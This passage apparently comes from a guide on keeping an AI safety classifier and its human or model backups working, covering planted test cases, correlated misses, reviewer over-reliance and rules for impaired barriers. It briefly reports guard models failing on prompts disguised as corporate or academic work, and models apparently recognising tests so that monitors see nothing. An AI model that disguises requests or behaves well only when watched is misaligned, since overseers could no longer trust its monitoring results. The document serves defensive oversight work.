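| Main blind spot | Dangers that appeared after someone wrote the set | Small changes in the system, masked by changes in the cases |

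An operator can run both a fixed set and an evolving set of planted cases and keep their results separate. When the operator changes the evolving set, it can run the old and new versions together for one round to see how much of any difference in results comes from the change in cases.

A detector may perform very differently on known and new failures, as a small experiment in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) illustrates. Wu built an automatic observer to find internal errors that a system of AI agents had turned into plausible text. Its fixed rules caught all six known failures in the test but none of the four that Wu had held back. With only four cases, the true detection rate for new failures could still be as high as 53%, but the rules clearly depended heavily on the incidents that inspired them. Wu also disabled each rule in turn and confirmed that the matching failure then got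 through. An operator can check a barrier test in the same way, by switching the classifier off. If the results stay good, something is wrong with the measurement.

A company could also test whether anyone would notice a new danger by holding back one class of danger and planting it later. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a similar experiment on traffic screened by Meta's Llama-Guard-3. The experiment holds back ten whole families of harm, then adds each one to clean traffic, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. A company running this test should use a realistic share, because 30% is 3,000 times the proportion of dangerous requests the chatbot company receives.

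### Stale, leaked and recognised tests

Planted cases cover only dangers that someone has thought of or already seen. They also become less useful over time, because attackers change their methods, published cases end up in training data, and staff learn what the tests look like.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the prompts from public sources correctly but only 33.8% of the 145 that Young had written or collected for the study. All ten models did worse on the new prompts, and the smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points. The models may have seen the public prompts in training. But the new prompts also differed in kind, since many presented a harmful request as corporate or academic work, so the results don't show how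 much of the drop is due to this exposure. Either way, a company that tested Qwen3Guard-8B only on public prompts would have greatly overestimated how well it handles requests like the new ones.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained models to stop pursuing hidden goals and found signs that the models could tell they were being tested, which cast doubt on the results. This concern is greatest when the operator plants opportunities for an AI agent to misbehave, because an agent that recognises the test may behave well and give the monitor nothing to detect. A small classifier cannot recognise a test, but it can learn to associate a phrase or layout with danger if the planted cases all share it.

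Regularly replacing the planted cases helps with all of these problems. *Bibliothèque d'images fictives ou d'images de menaces (TIP)* (2026), the list of approved TIP libraries from STAC, France's civil aviation technical service, shows the 2026 editions expiring on 31 December. Yearly replacement may suit guns and knives, which change slowly, but it is too slow for jailbreaks.

A company can also keep a sealed set of cases that the people who train and tune the classifier never see. Each use makes the set less secret, because the cases pass through live logs and reviewers read them. The set can also become less reliable as a test even if no text leaks. If engineers try twenty versions of the classifier and keep the one that does best on the sealed set, they have partly fitted the classifier to it. The company should therefore limit how many times it uses each sealed case, and can then move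 the case to the fixed regression set.

New cases can come from incidents. In its safeguards report for models at AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic lists ways to learn of attacks that get past its classifiers, including rewards for reporting them, outside threat intelligence and later analysis of traffic. It also plans to watch whether attacks sell for more than it pays for reports, because people might then sell an attack instead of reporting it. These cases are realistic, but they become available only after someone has found the weakness, and they exclude attacks that users have kept secret.

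Varying the attacks within each class of danger makes planted cases harder to memorise. Testers can change an attack's language, length and wording, or split it over several messages. A language model can easily produce such variants, but they may share its style and so add few independent cases. For TIP, Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend planting more threats in bags, where the images look realistic, while still planting some among loose items so that screeners keep looking there. A company should likewise keep some planted cases in every class and route, even those where real attacks seem unlikely.

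### Keeping planted cases from doing harm

A planted request could lead to a report to the police, inflate the attack statistics or end up in the training data. The operator therefore has to keep track of it without revealing to the classifier or the reviewers that it is a test. One solution is for testers to record the identifier of each planted request in a register outside the barrier before they send it, and to leave the request itself unmarked. Once the reviewer has decided or the hold has expired, a separate program looks up the identifier, cancels any further action and tells the reviewer that the case was a test. If the barrier misses the request, the program deletes the chatbot's answer before it leaves the company's servers.

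TIP works in much the same order. The European rules also require a message when a screener responds to an image in which the system planted nothing, so the screener knows that the alarm needs a real search. Reviewers need the same information, because someone who gets used to tests may mistake a real attack for another test.

Hospitals have less freedom to plant cases, because a nurse who hurries to a fictional patient is away from the real ones. A hospital can feed an artificial record to the monitor and end the test as soon as the nurse acknowledges the alert, but this doesn't test the response at the bedside.

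Safe substitutes can also weaken a test. According to HSToday, a security news site, TSA cannot use live explosives at airports, so it checks its scanners' image quality with a manufacturer's test kit. The US Government Accountability Office found that TSA had not validated the kit as a substitute for measuring detection. Chatbot testers face a similar problem if they leave dangerous technical detail out of their planted requests. The classifier may catch these milder requests but miss real dangerous ones, so experts should test it on both under controlled conditions before the company relies on the milder ones.

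Even if the tags are hidden, reviewers will soon recognize planted requests that always come from new accounts, arrive at nine in the morning or use the company's own network. The company can check for such patterns by training a simple program to tell planted requests from real dangerous ones using only details such as the account's age and the time of day. If the program does better than chance, the planted requests have a giveaway that the testers need to remove.

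The operator also has to remove planted cases from its records. The chatbot company's classifier catches about 665 real dangerous requests a week. If 190 planted ones stayed in the count, attacks would look 29% more common than they are. If planted cases stayed in the retraining data, the classifier would learn to recognize the test from the ones it caught, and the ones it missed might be labeled "harmless". Removal can also fail. Wu reports that the observer contaminated its own evidence file during development. Comparing the number of cases sent with the number removed would reveal most such errors.

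The register needs strong protection, because an attacker who could add an entry might get a real attack dismissed as a test. Each identifier should work only once and only for the exact text the testers recorded, and few people should be able to create one.

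## When people or other models back up the barrier

An operator can guard against a classifier's misses by adding a backup, such as a second model or a person who examines the same cases. The backup helps only when it catches a case the classifier misses, so its value depends on how often the two fail on different cases.

The chatbot company's classifier misses 5% of the dangerous requests it scores. Suppose the company adds a second model that also misses 5%, and blocks any request that either model flags. If the misses are independent, 5% × 5% = 0.25% of dangerous requests get past both models, or about one every four days. If the second model also misses half of the requests the classifier misses, 5% × 50% = 2.5% get past both, or two to three a day. Adding the second model then cuts misses by a factor of 2, instead of the factor of 20 the company would expect if it assumed independence.

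Misses can overlap even when two models share no code or training data, because some cases are hard for any model. Suppose 90% of dangerous requests are easy and each model misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each model misses 41% of those. Each model then misses 5% overall. Even if the models fail independently within each group, together they miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%

which is nearly seven times the 0.25% that the simple multiplication gives.

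### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, the company needs dangerous requests whose correct answers it knows, such as planted cases. Both models have to score all of them, including those that the classifier has already flagged. The results for 400 requests might look like this:

| | Second model catches | Second model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 370 | 10 |
| Classifier misses | 10 | 10 |

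Of the 400 requests, 30 got past at least one model. The classifier missed 20, and the second model also missed 10 of those, so the overlap is 50% and the joint miss rate is 10 / 400 = 2.5%. With only 20 classifier misses, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The 370 requests that both models caught don't narrow that range, so testers should look for more requests that get past the classifier. If they found 100 and the second model also missed half of them, the range would shrink to about 40% to 60%.

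Testers have to pick those requests without regard to what the second model does. Once both models are running, only attacks that get past both cause harm, so the overlap measured from incidents would be 100% however good the second model was.

Disagreements in live traffic mislead in the opposite direction. Reviewers who check every request on which the models disagree would find the 20 that only one model missed, but not the 10 that both missed. A standard way to estimate the number that both missed is to multiply the two counts of single misses and divide by the number that both models caught, which gives 10 × 10 / 370 ≈ 0.3 instead of 10. This method assumes that the models' misses are independent, which is what the company wants to find out.

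Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, warn about this assumption and give an exact formula for joint errors. If two models have miss rates p1 and p2, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share of dangerous cases that both miss is

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))

If two checks each miss 5% of cases, their joint miss rate is 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If half of the cases missed by one are also missed by the other, ρ is about 0.47. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint miss rate, from 0.25% to 0.7%.

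An operator can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models two opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. A company could use the same check by asking two language models whether a request is dangerous and, separately, whether it is harmless. The check gives a minimum count of shared errors, because a model that consistently calls a dangerous request harmless never contradicts itself. In the study, it detected between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and method.

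### Shared errors between language models

Many companies already use one language model to check another, and several research groups have measured how often such models fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

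Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Pairs of accurate models also did so more often, even when they had no known connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a link between them.

These percentages are not overlaps in the sense a barrier needs. A classifier that answers only "dangerous" or "harmless" has just one way to miss, so two classifiers that miss the same request always give the same wrong answer. The operator needs to know how often both are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to this:

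κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions, and both would be wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5%. For questions with more than two options, Goel and colleagues also use the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

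Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. In another experiment, nine models graded the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A model that checks another's work may therefore miss mistakes it would have made itself. Both 2025 studies rely largely on multiple-choice tests, and neither shows why the errors are similar.

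Newer studies ask how much a whole panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, n models with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, which is about 2.2 here. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

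Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a task with clearer answers, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The errors of weaker models with downloadable weights had a correlation of 0.20 with each other and only 0.07 with those of the strongest commercial models.

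The table applies these correlations to two detectors that each miss 5%. It is only an illustration, because the correlations come from models that were doing other tasks, and most of those models made far more errors.

| Source | Models compared | Error correlation | Joint miss rate at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Three strong models from different companies | 0.56 | 2.9% |
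| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Pairs of open-weight models | 0.25 | 1.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models | 0.20 | 1.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A strong model and an open-weight one | 0.07 | 0.6% |

Buying the second model from another supplier may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models by training probes to read whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family did not reliably predict which pair would work best. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation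 of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, when estimating quantities, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other models.

A weaker model can be the better backup if it fails on different cases. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the open-weight models were wrong 34% of the time on average. If the company's backup model missed 34% of dangerous requests, but its misses had a correlation of only 0.07 with the classifier's, the joint miss rate would be about 2.4%. A second strong model with a correlation of 0.56 would give 2.9%. The weaker model would probably raise many more false alarms, which may rule it out. Still, the company should choose by the joint miss rate and the joint false alarm rate on its own cases, and treat a supplier's accuracy figure as a starting point.

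The evidence on safety classifiers is less direct. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of them on content that breaks particular platforms' rules. For Instagram's rules, the average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for people misrepresenting their identity. Two classifiers that are both weak at detecting misrepresented identity would offer little protection against it, even if they seldom missed the same hate speech. The published averages do not show how often different classifiers missed the same items.

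An average correlation can hide this kind of weakness. Hossain and colleagues took items on which a group of biased models already favoured the same response, and reversed the correct answers to some of them so that the models failed together. As the share of reversed items rose to 20%, the majority decisions became less reliable, but the average correlation between the models' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. An operator who watched only that average would have concluded that the models had become more independent. The operator should therefore calculate the overlap separately for each class of danger and each language, and again whenever a new attack appears.

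### People as the backup

A person can catch a model's misses only by looking at cases that the model did not flag. The chatbot company's reviewers see only flagged requests, so they are a second step that depends on the model, not a backup for it. A nurse who visits every patient and a radiologist who reads every X-ray are backups, but the model can change how carefully they look.

Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 20% of fractures, and an assistant that marks suspected fractures also misses 20%. If their misses were independent and the radiologist accepted every correct mark, they would together miss 4%. In general, the joint miss rate is

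m × u + (1 − m) × d

where m is the assistant's miss rate, u is the share of unmarked fractures that the radiologist also misses, and d is the share of correctly marked fractures that the radiologist dismisses.

Over-reliance raises u. If the radiologist starts treating unmarked X-rays as normal and misses 60% of the unmarked fractures, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all fractures. Over-reliance may not explain all of the 60%, since fractures that the assistant misses are probably harder to see. Alarm fatigue raises d. If the assistant marks so many healthy bones that the radiologist also dismisses 10% of the correct marks, the pair misses another 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The total is 20%, the same share that the radiologist missed when working alone.

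*Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a review of AI that helps doctors examine the digestive tract, reports that doctors who use such systems often perform worse than the AI alone, because they accept wrong advice and dismiss valid alerts. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* adds that people may stop trusting a system after they see it make errors or raise too many alerts.

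People naturally start dismissing alerts when most of them are false. At the chatbot company, the reviewers' overall accuracy would not reveal this, because nearly all the requests they see are harmless. The company can instead compare the share of planted requests that reviewers confirm early and late in a shift, and on quiet and busy days.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as in the experiments behind threat image projection at airports. A good model makes this worse for anyone who checks what it passed, because it lets few targets through. Someone who read the chatbot company's unflagged requests at two minutes each would come across a dangerous one about every 830 eight-hour shifts, or once in three or four years of work. We can't expect anyone to stay alert for that long without planted cases.

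### Does an assistant weaken unaided skill?

A person who relies on an assistant may also get worse at working without it. That would weaken the backup when it is most needed, when the assistant is down or its miss rate has risen. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

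| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The assisted rate was no higher than the doctors' rate before they had the system, but a centre that compared only the last two rows would conclude that the AI helped. The differences between the assisted rate and the two unaided rates could both be due to chance.

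Budzyń and colleagues suspect over-reliance, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the change, and other things changed too. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres had room for patients from the waiting list. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which would happen if luck had partly raised those rates. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

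Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the study in a letter to the journal with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They distinguish automation bias, in which a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, from a slower shift of attention to other parts of the job. They consider the shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

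A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
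|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of vigilance could appear while doctors alternate and fade once they stop using AI.

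Results from Japan count somewhat against that explanation. *Reply to Henry and East*, a February 2026 letter from the researchers behind a three-year study there, reports that unaided detection held steady even though the study's doctors alternated throughout. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have masked a loss. It is therefore still uncertain whether AI causes deskilling in colonoscopy, and a hospital that wants to know whether its own staff are affected has to measure it.

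### Health checks for a person and an assistant

The direct way to measure joint performance is to put cases with known answers into the normal workload and record both what the assistant advised and what the person decided. Suppose a hospital plants 200 X-rays with fractures. The assistant marks 160, and the radiologist confirms 144 of those. The radiologist also finds 16 of the 40 unmarked fractures. Together they catch 160 of 200, or 80%. The hospital then has to compare this with the radiologist's detection rate on similar X-rays without the assistant. If that rate is also 80%, the assistant has not improved detection, even though the radiologist confirmed 90% of its correct marks.

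Four simpler indicators can help explain such a result, but each can mislead if the hospital uses it alone.

The override rate is the share of cases in which the person rejects the assistant's advice. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 10% of X-rays. A radiologist who corrects exactly those errors has an override rate of 10%. Another who rejects one answer in ten at random has the same rate, but leaves the assistant's errors on 9% of the X-rays and adds new errors to another 9%. A falling rate could mean that the assistant has improved or that the radiologist has stopped checking. The hospital therefore has to check who was right in a sample of overrides and a sample of accepted answers. It should also log an override when the radiologist finds a fracture on an X-ray that the assistant left unmarked, because a backup matters most in those cases.

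Time per review can reveal approvals that are too quick for anyone to have looked at the image. The hospital should track the share of reviews below a minimum plausible time, because a few long reviews can offset many very short ones in an average. More time does not necessarily mean better detection. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors spent longer inspecting the bowel while the AI was on but did not find more growths, although the trial recorded times only for examinations without biopsies or removals. Recorded time can also include interruptions, such as a phone call taken with the screen open.

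The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to plant wrong advice and count how often people accept it. The hospital takes X-rays with known answers and has the assistant give the radiologist a wrong answer for each. If the radiologist accepts a false "no fracture" on 24 of 40 X-rays, the rate is 60%, with a plausible range of 43% to 75%. Some of those fractures are hard to see, so the hospital also needs to measure how often radiologists miss them on the same X-rays without advice. If they miss 20%, the wrong advice accounts for the other 40 percentage points.

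This test is too easy if the hospital plants wrong advice on obvious fractures, since a real assistant tends to fail on difficult ones. Errors the assistant has made in the past are a better choice. Too many planted errors can also teach staff to distrust the assistant and reject more of its good advice. The system must reveal each test before anyone acts on the result.

Performance with the assistant switched off shows what protection remains during an outage. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking results with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling regular periods of work or simulation without it. The results without AI could be too favourable, because people who know the assistant is off may concentrate harder than they would in a sudden outage. The hospital also needs to measure unaided performance before introducing the assistant, because by the time of a later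 measurement it may already have fallen, as it had in Poland.

These comparisons need many cases if the hospital relies on ordinary patients, most of whom have nothing to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 76 such examinations each over the two periods combined, so a hospital could use these figures to judge a department but not an individual doctor.

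## Deciding whether the barrier is impaired and what to do

Once an operator has its readings, someone has to decide whether the barrier still works. Without a rule, people can easily explain a bad reading away. At Buncefield, supervisors freed the stuck gauge and carried on, often without logging the fault. Before the readings come in, an operator should therefore set a limit for each one and decide what to do if a reading crosses it.

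### From readings to a status

The chatbot company could use rules like these:

| Reading | Limit | Outside the limit | Reading expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case sent every ten minutes | Reaches the reviewer's screen | Impaired | 30 minutes |
| Coverage of all requests | At least 94% | Impaired | 2 days |
| Coverage of each route that has the classifier | At least 99% | Impaired | 2 days |
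| Weekly planted test of the classifier | At most 15 misses in 200 | Impaired | 10 days |
| Reviewers' decisions on planted cases | At least 85% confirmed | Impaired | 10 days |
| Drift monitor | Alarm level set on the company's own traffic | Investigate within 2 days | 1 day |

The barrier counts as impaired if any reading is outside a decisive limit. If all readings are within their limits but at least one has expired, the barrier's status is unknown. The barrier counts as effective only if every reading is current and within its limit.

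Coverage and the planted test are decisive because they measure lost protection directly. A request without a score has no protection from the classifier, and if a planted case gets through, a real request like it probably would too. A drift alarm is weaker evidence because scores can change for other reasons, such as a school holiday. In the Canadian study of chest X-rays, the alarm went off while the model's average performance hardly changed. So a drift alarm starts an investigation but doesn't change the barrier's status. If nobody finishes the investigation within two days, the status becomes unknown, so that staff can't keep it green by ignoring the alarm.

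The list of decisive readings should be short. If the company used ten, and each wrongly crossed its limit in 4% of weeks, a healthy barrier would count as impaired about one week in three, and staff would soon stop taking the status seriously.

Joseph's grading scheme has no "unknown" grade. When a barrier's inspection is overdue, she downgrades it to "partially effective" if something else compensates for it. That is reasonable for a relief valve, whose condition changes over years, but a new attack can raise a classifier's miss rate from 5% to 30% within days. A dashboard that keeps showing the last good result has the same fault as the stuck gauge at Buncefield. Under the company's rules, the US airports that reported no results from planted threats in 2013 would have had the status "unknown" for that year.

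An unknown status should also have consequences, or the company will have little reason to resolve it. While the status is unknown, the company should not launch anything that relies on the classifier. It should run the missing check within a day and treat the barrier as impaired if it can't. That deadline is reasonable because a planted test takes reviewers only about six hours.

### What an average hides

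Managers often want a single health score, but an average can hide the complete failure of one link in the barrier. Suppose the company averages the five links in its chain: coverage, uptime, detection, review and timely action. In a normal week these are 0.94, 0.999, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, and the score is 95%. Then a fault gives every request a danger score of zero, so detection falls to zero and the barrier stops no dangerous requests. The health score falls only to 76%, which a dashboard might show as a yellow light.

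The average is misleading because four working links can't make up for one that has failed. The product of the five figures would correctly be zero, but it can also hide a failure if the company pools all its traffic. If the barrier stops 79% of dangerous requests in nine of ten equally common languages and none in the tenth, the overall figure is 71%. The company can still publish a summary figure, but it should base the barrier's status on the worst reading and identify that reading.

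### One week at the chatbot company

On a Monday, the company releases an update to its current app. The readings for the week are as follows:

| Reading | Usual value | This week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case every ten minutes | Arrives | Arrives | Within limit |
| Coverage of the current app | 99.9% | 90.0% from Monday | Outside limit |
| Coverage of all requests | 94.0% | 91.2% from Monday | Outside limit |
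| Drift monitor | No alarm | Alarm on Wednesday | Investigate |
| Planted cases missed by the classifier | About 10 of 200 | 17 of 200 on Friday | Outside limit |
| Planted cases confirmed by reviewers | 90% | 90% | Within limit |

The barrier is impaired from Monday because about 30,000 app requests a day now get no score. The company should mark it as impaired on Tuesday morning, when the first day's count comes in, and need not wait for the drift monitor or the planted test.

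The drift alarm might only reflect the missing requests. They were about 3% of the scored traffic, and if app users write differently from other users, their absence alone could shift the scores enough to set off a sensitive monitor. But the missing requests can't explain Friday's result, because all 200 planted cases reached the classifier.

The 17 misses in 200 do not show that the classifier meets the 10% limit on its miss rate. The observed rate is 8.5%, but the plausible range is about 5% to 13%. A classifier that misses 5% would produce 17 or more misses only about 2% of the time, while one that misses 10% would do so 79% of the time. The result could still be bad luck, since a healthy classifier fails the company's rule two or three times a year. The company accepted these false alarms when it set the rule, and changing the rule on the day of a bad result would defeat its purpose.

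PSA gives another reason for caution. Several small departures from requirements can be critical in combination, so it wants companies to assess them together. If only coverage had fallen, the whole barrier would still stop about 76% of dangerous requests. If only the miss rate had risen to 8.5%, the figure would also be about 76%. With both changes it is

0.912 × 0.999 × 0.915 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.735

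Two problems that the barrier could have tolerated separately have together pushed it below 74.5%, the lowest figure the company accepted when it set its limits.

The company should next break the 17 misses down by route. Suppose 60 of the planted cases went through the current app and the classifier missed 12 of them, or 20%. On the other routes it missed 5 of 140, or 3.6%. If the app made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Suppose engineers then trace all three warnings to the app's update, which sends the classifier a user's last ten messages in one block instead of only the newest. Some blocks are so long that the classifier runs out of time, which explains the missing scores. In others, the harmless messages dilute the dangerous one.

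### Responses and what they cost

The company can restore protection in several ways, some of which require far more resources than others. The table assumes that reviewers need two minutes per request and that one request in 10,000 is dangerous.

| Response | Cost per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold everywhere, so that the false alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 1% | 4,850 more reviews: 162 hours, or 20 people | Does nothing for requests without a score |
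| Lower it to the same extent for the app only | 1,350 more reviews: 45 hours, or 6 people | The same |
| Have people read the app requests without a score | 30,000 reviews: 1,000 hours, or 125 people | Few companies have the staff |
| Refuse app requests without a score | 30,000 refusals, about 3 of them of dangerous requests | Does nothing for requests that the classifier scores too low |
| Return the app to its earlier version | Loss of the new features | May be slow if the change is on users' phones |
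| Stop the app | 300,200 refusals, about 30 of them of dangerous requests | Users may move to the old app, which has no classifier |

Lowering the threshold is the quickest change, but it works only if the missed requests scored just below the old threshold. The company can check the scores of the 17 misses to find out. The change also requires the extra reviewers. Suppose the lower threshold reduces the miss rate from 8.5% to 6%, but the same staff handle twice as many requests and their confirmation rate drops from 90% to 85%. The whole barrier would then stop about 71% of dangerous requests, less than the 73.5% it stopped before.

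Restricting the function is often cheaper than adding staff. The company could let the app answer only messages below a certain length, or turn off answers on a few dangerous subjects. Some users would lose something useful, but most would notice little difference.

Returning to an earlier version is the best response in this case because it removes the cause, but the company has to roll back the right component. The classifier has not changed, so going back to last month's classifier would not help and might bring back misses that later training had fixed. If the message format is set on the company's servers, engineers can restore it within minutes. Until then, refusing the 30,000 requests that have no score is harsh but defensible, because the classifier is there to block help with weapons that could kill many people.

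Stopping is a realistic option only if someone has already built a way to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A long stop is expensive, and so are some of the measures that make it unnecessary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and said its new monitoring requires about a fifth more computing.

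### Compensating measures, time limits and bypasses

Most of these responses are compensating measures, and PSA expects operators to decide on some of them in advance. Such a measure has to reduce risk where protection was lost. The weakness here is in the app, so extra reviewers for the website would not count. The company can verify a measure by sending another batch of planted cases through the app while the measure is in place.

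Other industries add deadlines. An American airline may fly with a broken item if it is on a regulator-approved minimum equipment list. The airline typically has 3, 10 or 120 days to repair it, depending on the item's category. At US nuclear power stations, the technical specifications in the operating licence set similar limits. If one emergency diesel generator is out of service, the operator often has 72 hours to restore it and must otherwise shut down the reactor. Both systems set the deadline before the fault occurs, so nobody has to argue for a shutdown when work is busy.

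The chatbot company can derive a deadline from the extra harm it is willing to accept:

time limit = (extra dangerous requests accepted per incident) / (extra dangerous requests per day)

In the example, the barrier stops about 78 dangerous requests a day instead of 84, so roughly 5.5 more get through each day (the difference before rounding). If the company accepts at most 20 extra in any one incident, it reaches that limit a little over three and a half days after the fault begins. A company that waited for Friday's planted test would already have reached it. An effective compensating measure reduces the number that get through each day and gives the company more time.

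Deliberately switching off a barrier needs stricter control than a fault does, because it can look like routine work. An engineer might turn off the classifier for an hour because it is slowing down the chatbot, then forget to turn it back on. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, permits a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. For a barrier model, someone outside the engineer's team should approve each bypass. The bypass should also expire automatically after a set time, because a forgotten bypass can otherwise stay in place, as the test lever at Buncefield allowed.

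### Returning to service

The evidence the company needs before it calls the barrier effective again depends on whether it has changed anything. If it found no cause for the 17 misses and suspects bad luck, it could repeat the test. It should then combine the results rather than keep the better one, because a classifier with a 10% miss rate passes a single 200-case test 14% of the time but passes at least one of two tests 26% of the time. For 400 cases the alarm is at 28 misses, so the second batch may contain at most 10. A classifier with a 10% miss rate would meet that limit only about 1% of the time. A healthy one would meet it 58% of the time, so the company might need a third batch to clear it.

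If the company has fixed a cause, as in the example, the old result no longer applies and a new test can start from zero. The new test should concentrate on the part that failed. With 100 new planted cases through the app and an alarm at 10 misses, a miss rate of 20% would almost certainly set off the alarm. The company should keep its compensating measures until the new test passes and the app's coverage count returns to 99%, because removing them earlier would leave users with an untested barrier.

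Retraining demands more. A retrained classifier is a new barrier with an old name, because it may miss dangers that the previous version caught reliably. An average can hide this. Suppose the company runs both versions on its fixed regression set of 400 dangerous cases:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 368 | 12 |
| Old version misses | 16 | 4 |

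The new version misses 16 cases and the old one missed 20, which lowers the miss rate from 5% to 4%, but the old version caught 12 of those 16. If 9 of the 12 belong to one class of danger with 30 cases in the set, the miss rate for that class has risen from 0% to 30%. Attackers who find the gap will use it. The company should therefore read every newly missed case and hold the release if they cluster in one class.

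To requalify, the new version has to pass a test with fresh planted cases as well as the fixed set, because engineers have probably seen the fixed set and may have trained on some of its cases. Before the test with fresh cases, the company has to reset the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 0.5% on current traffic, which it can do by running the new version beside the old one for a few days without acting on the new version's verdicts. The drift monitor also needs a new reference window, and if a second model serves as a backup, the company has to measure again how much the two models' misses overlap.

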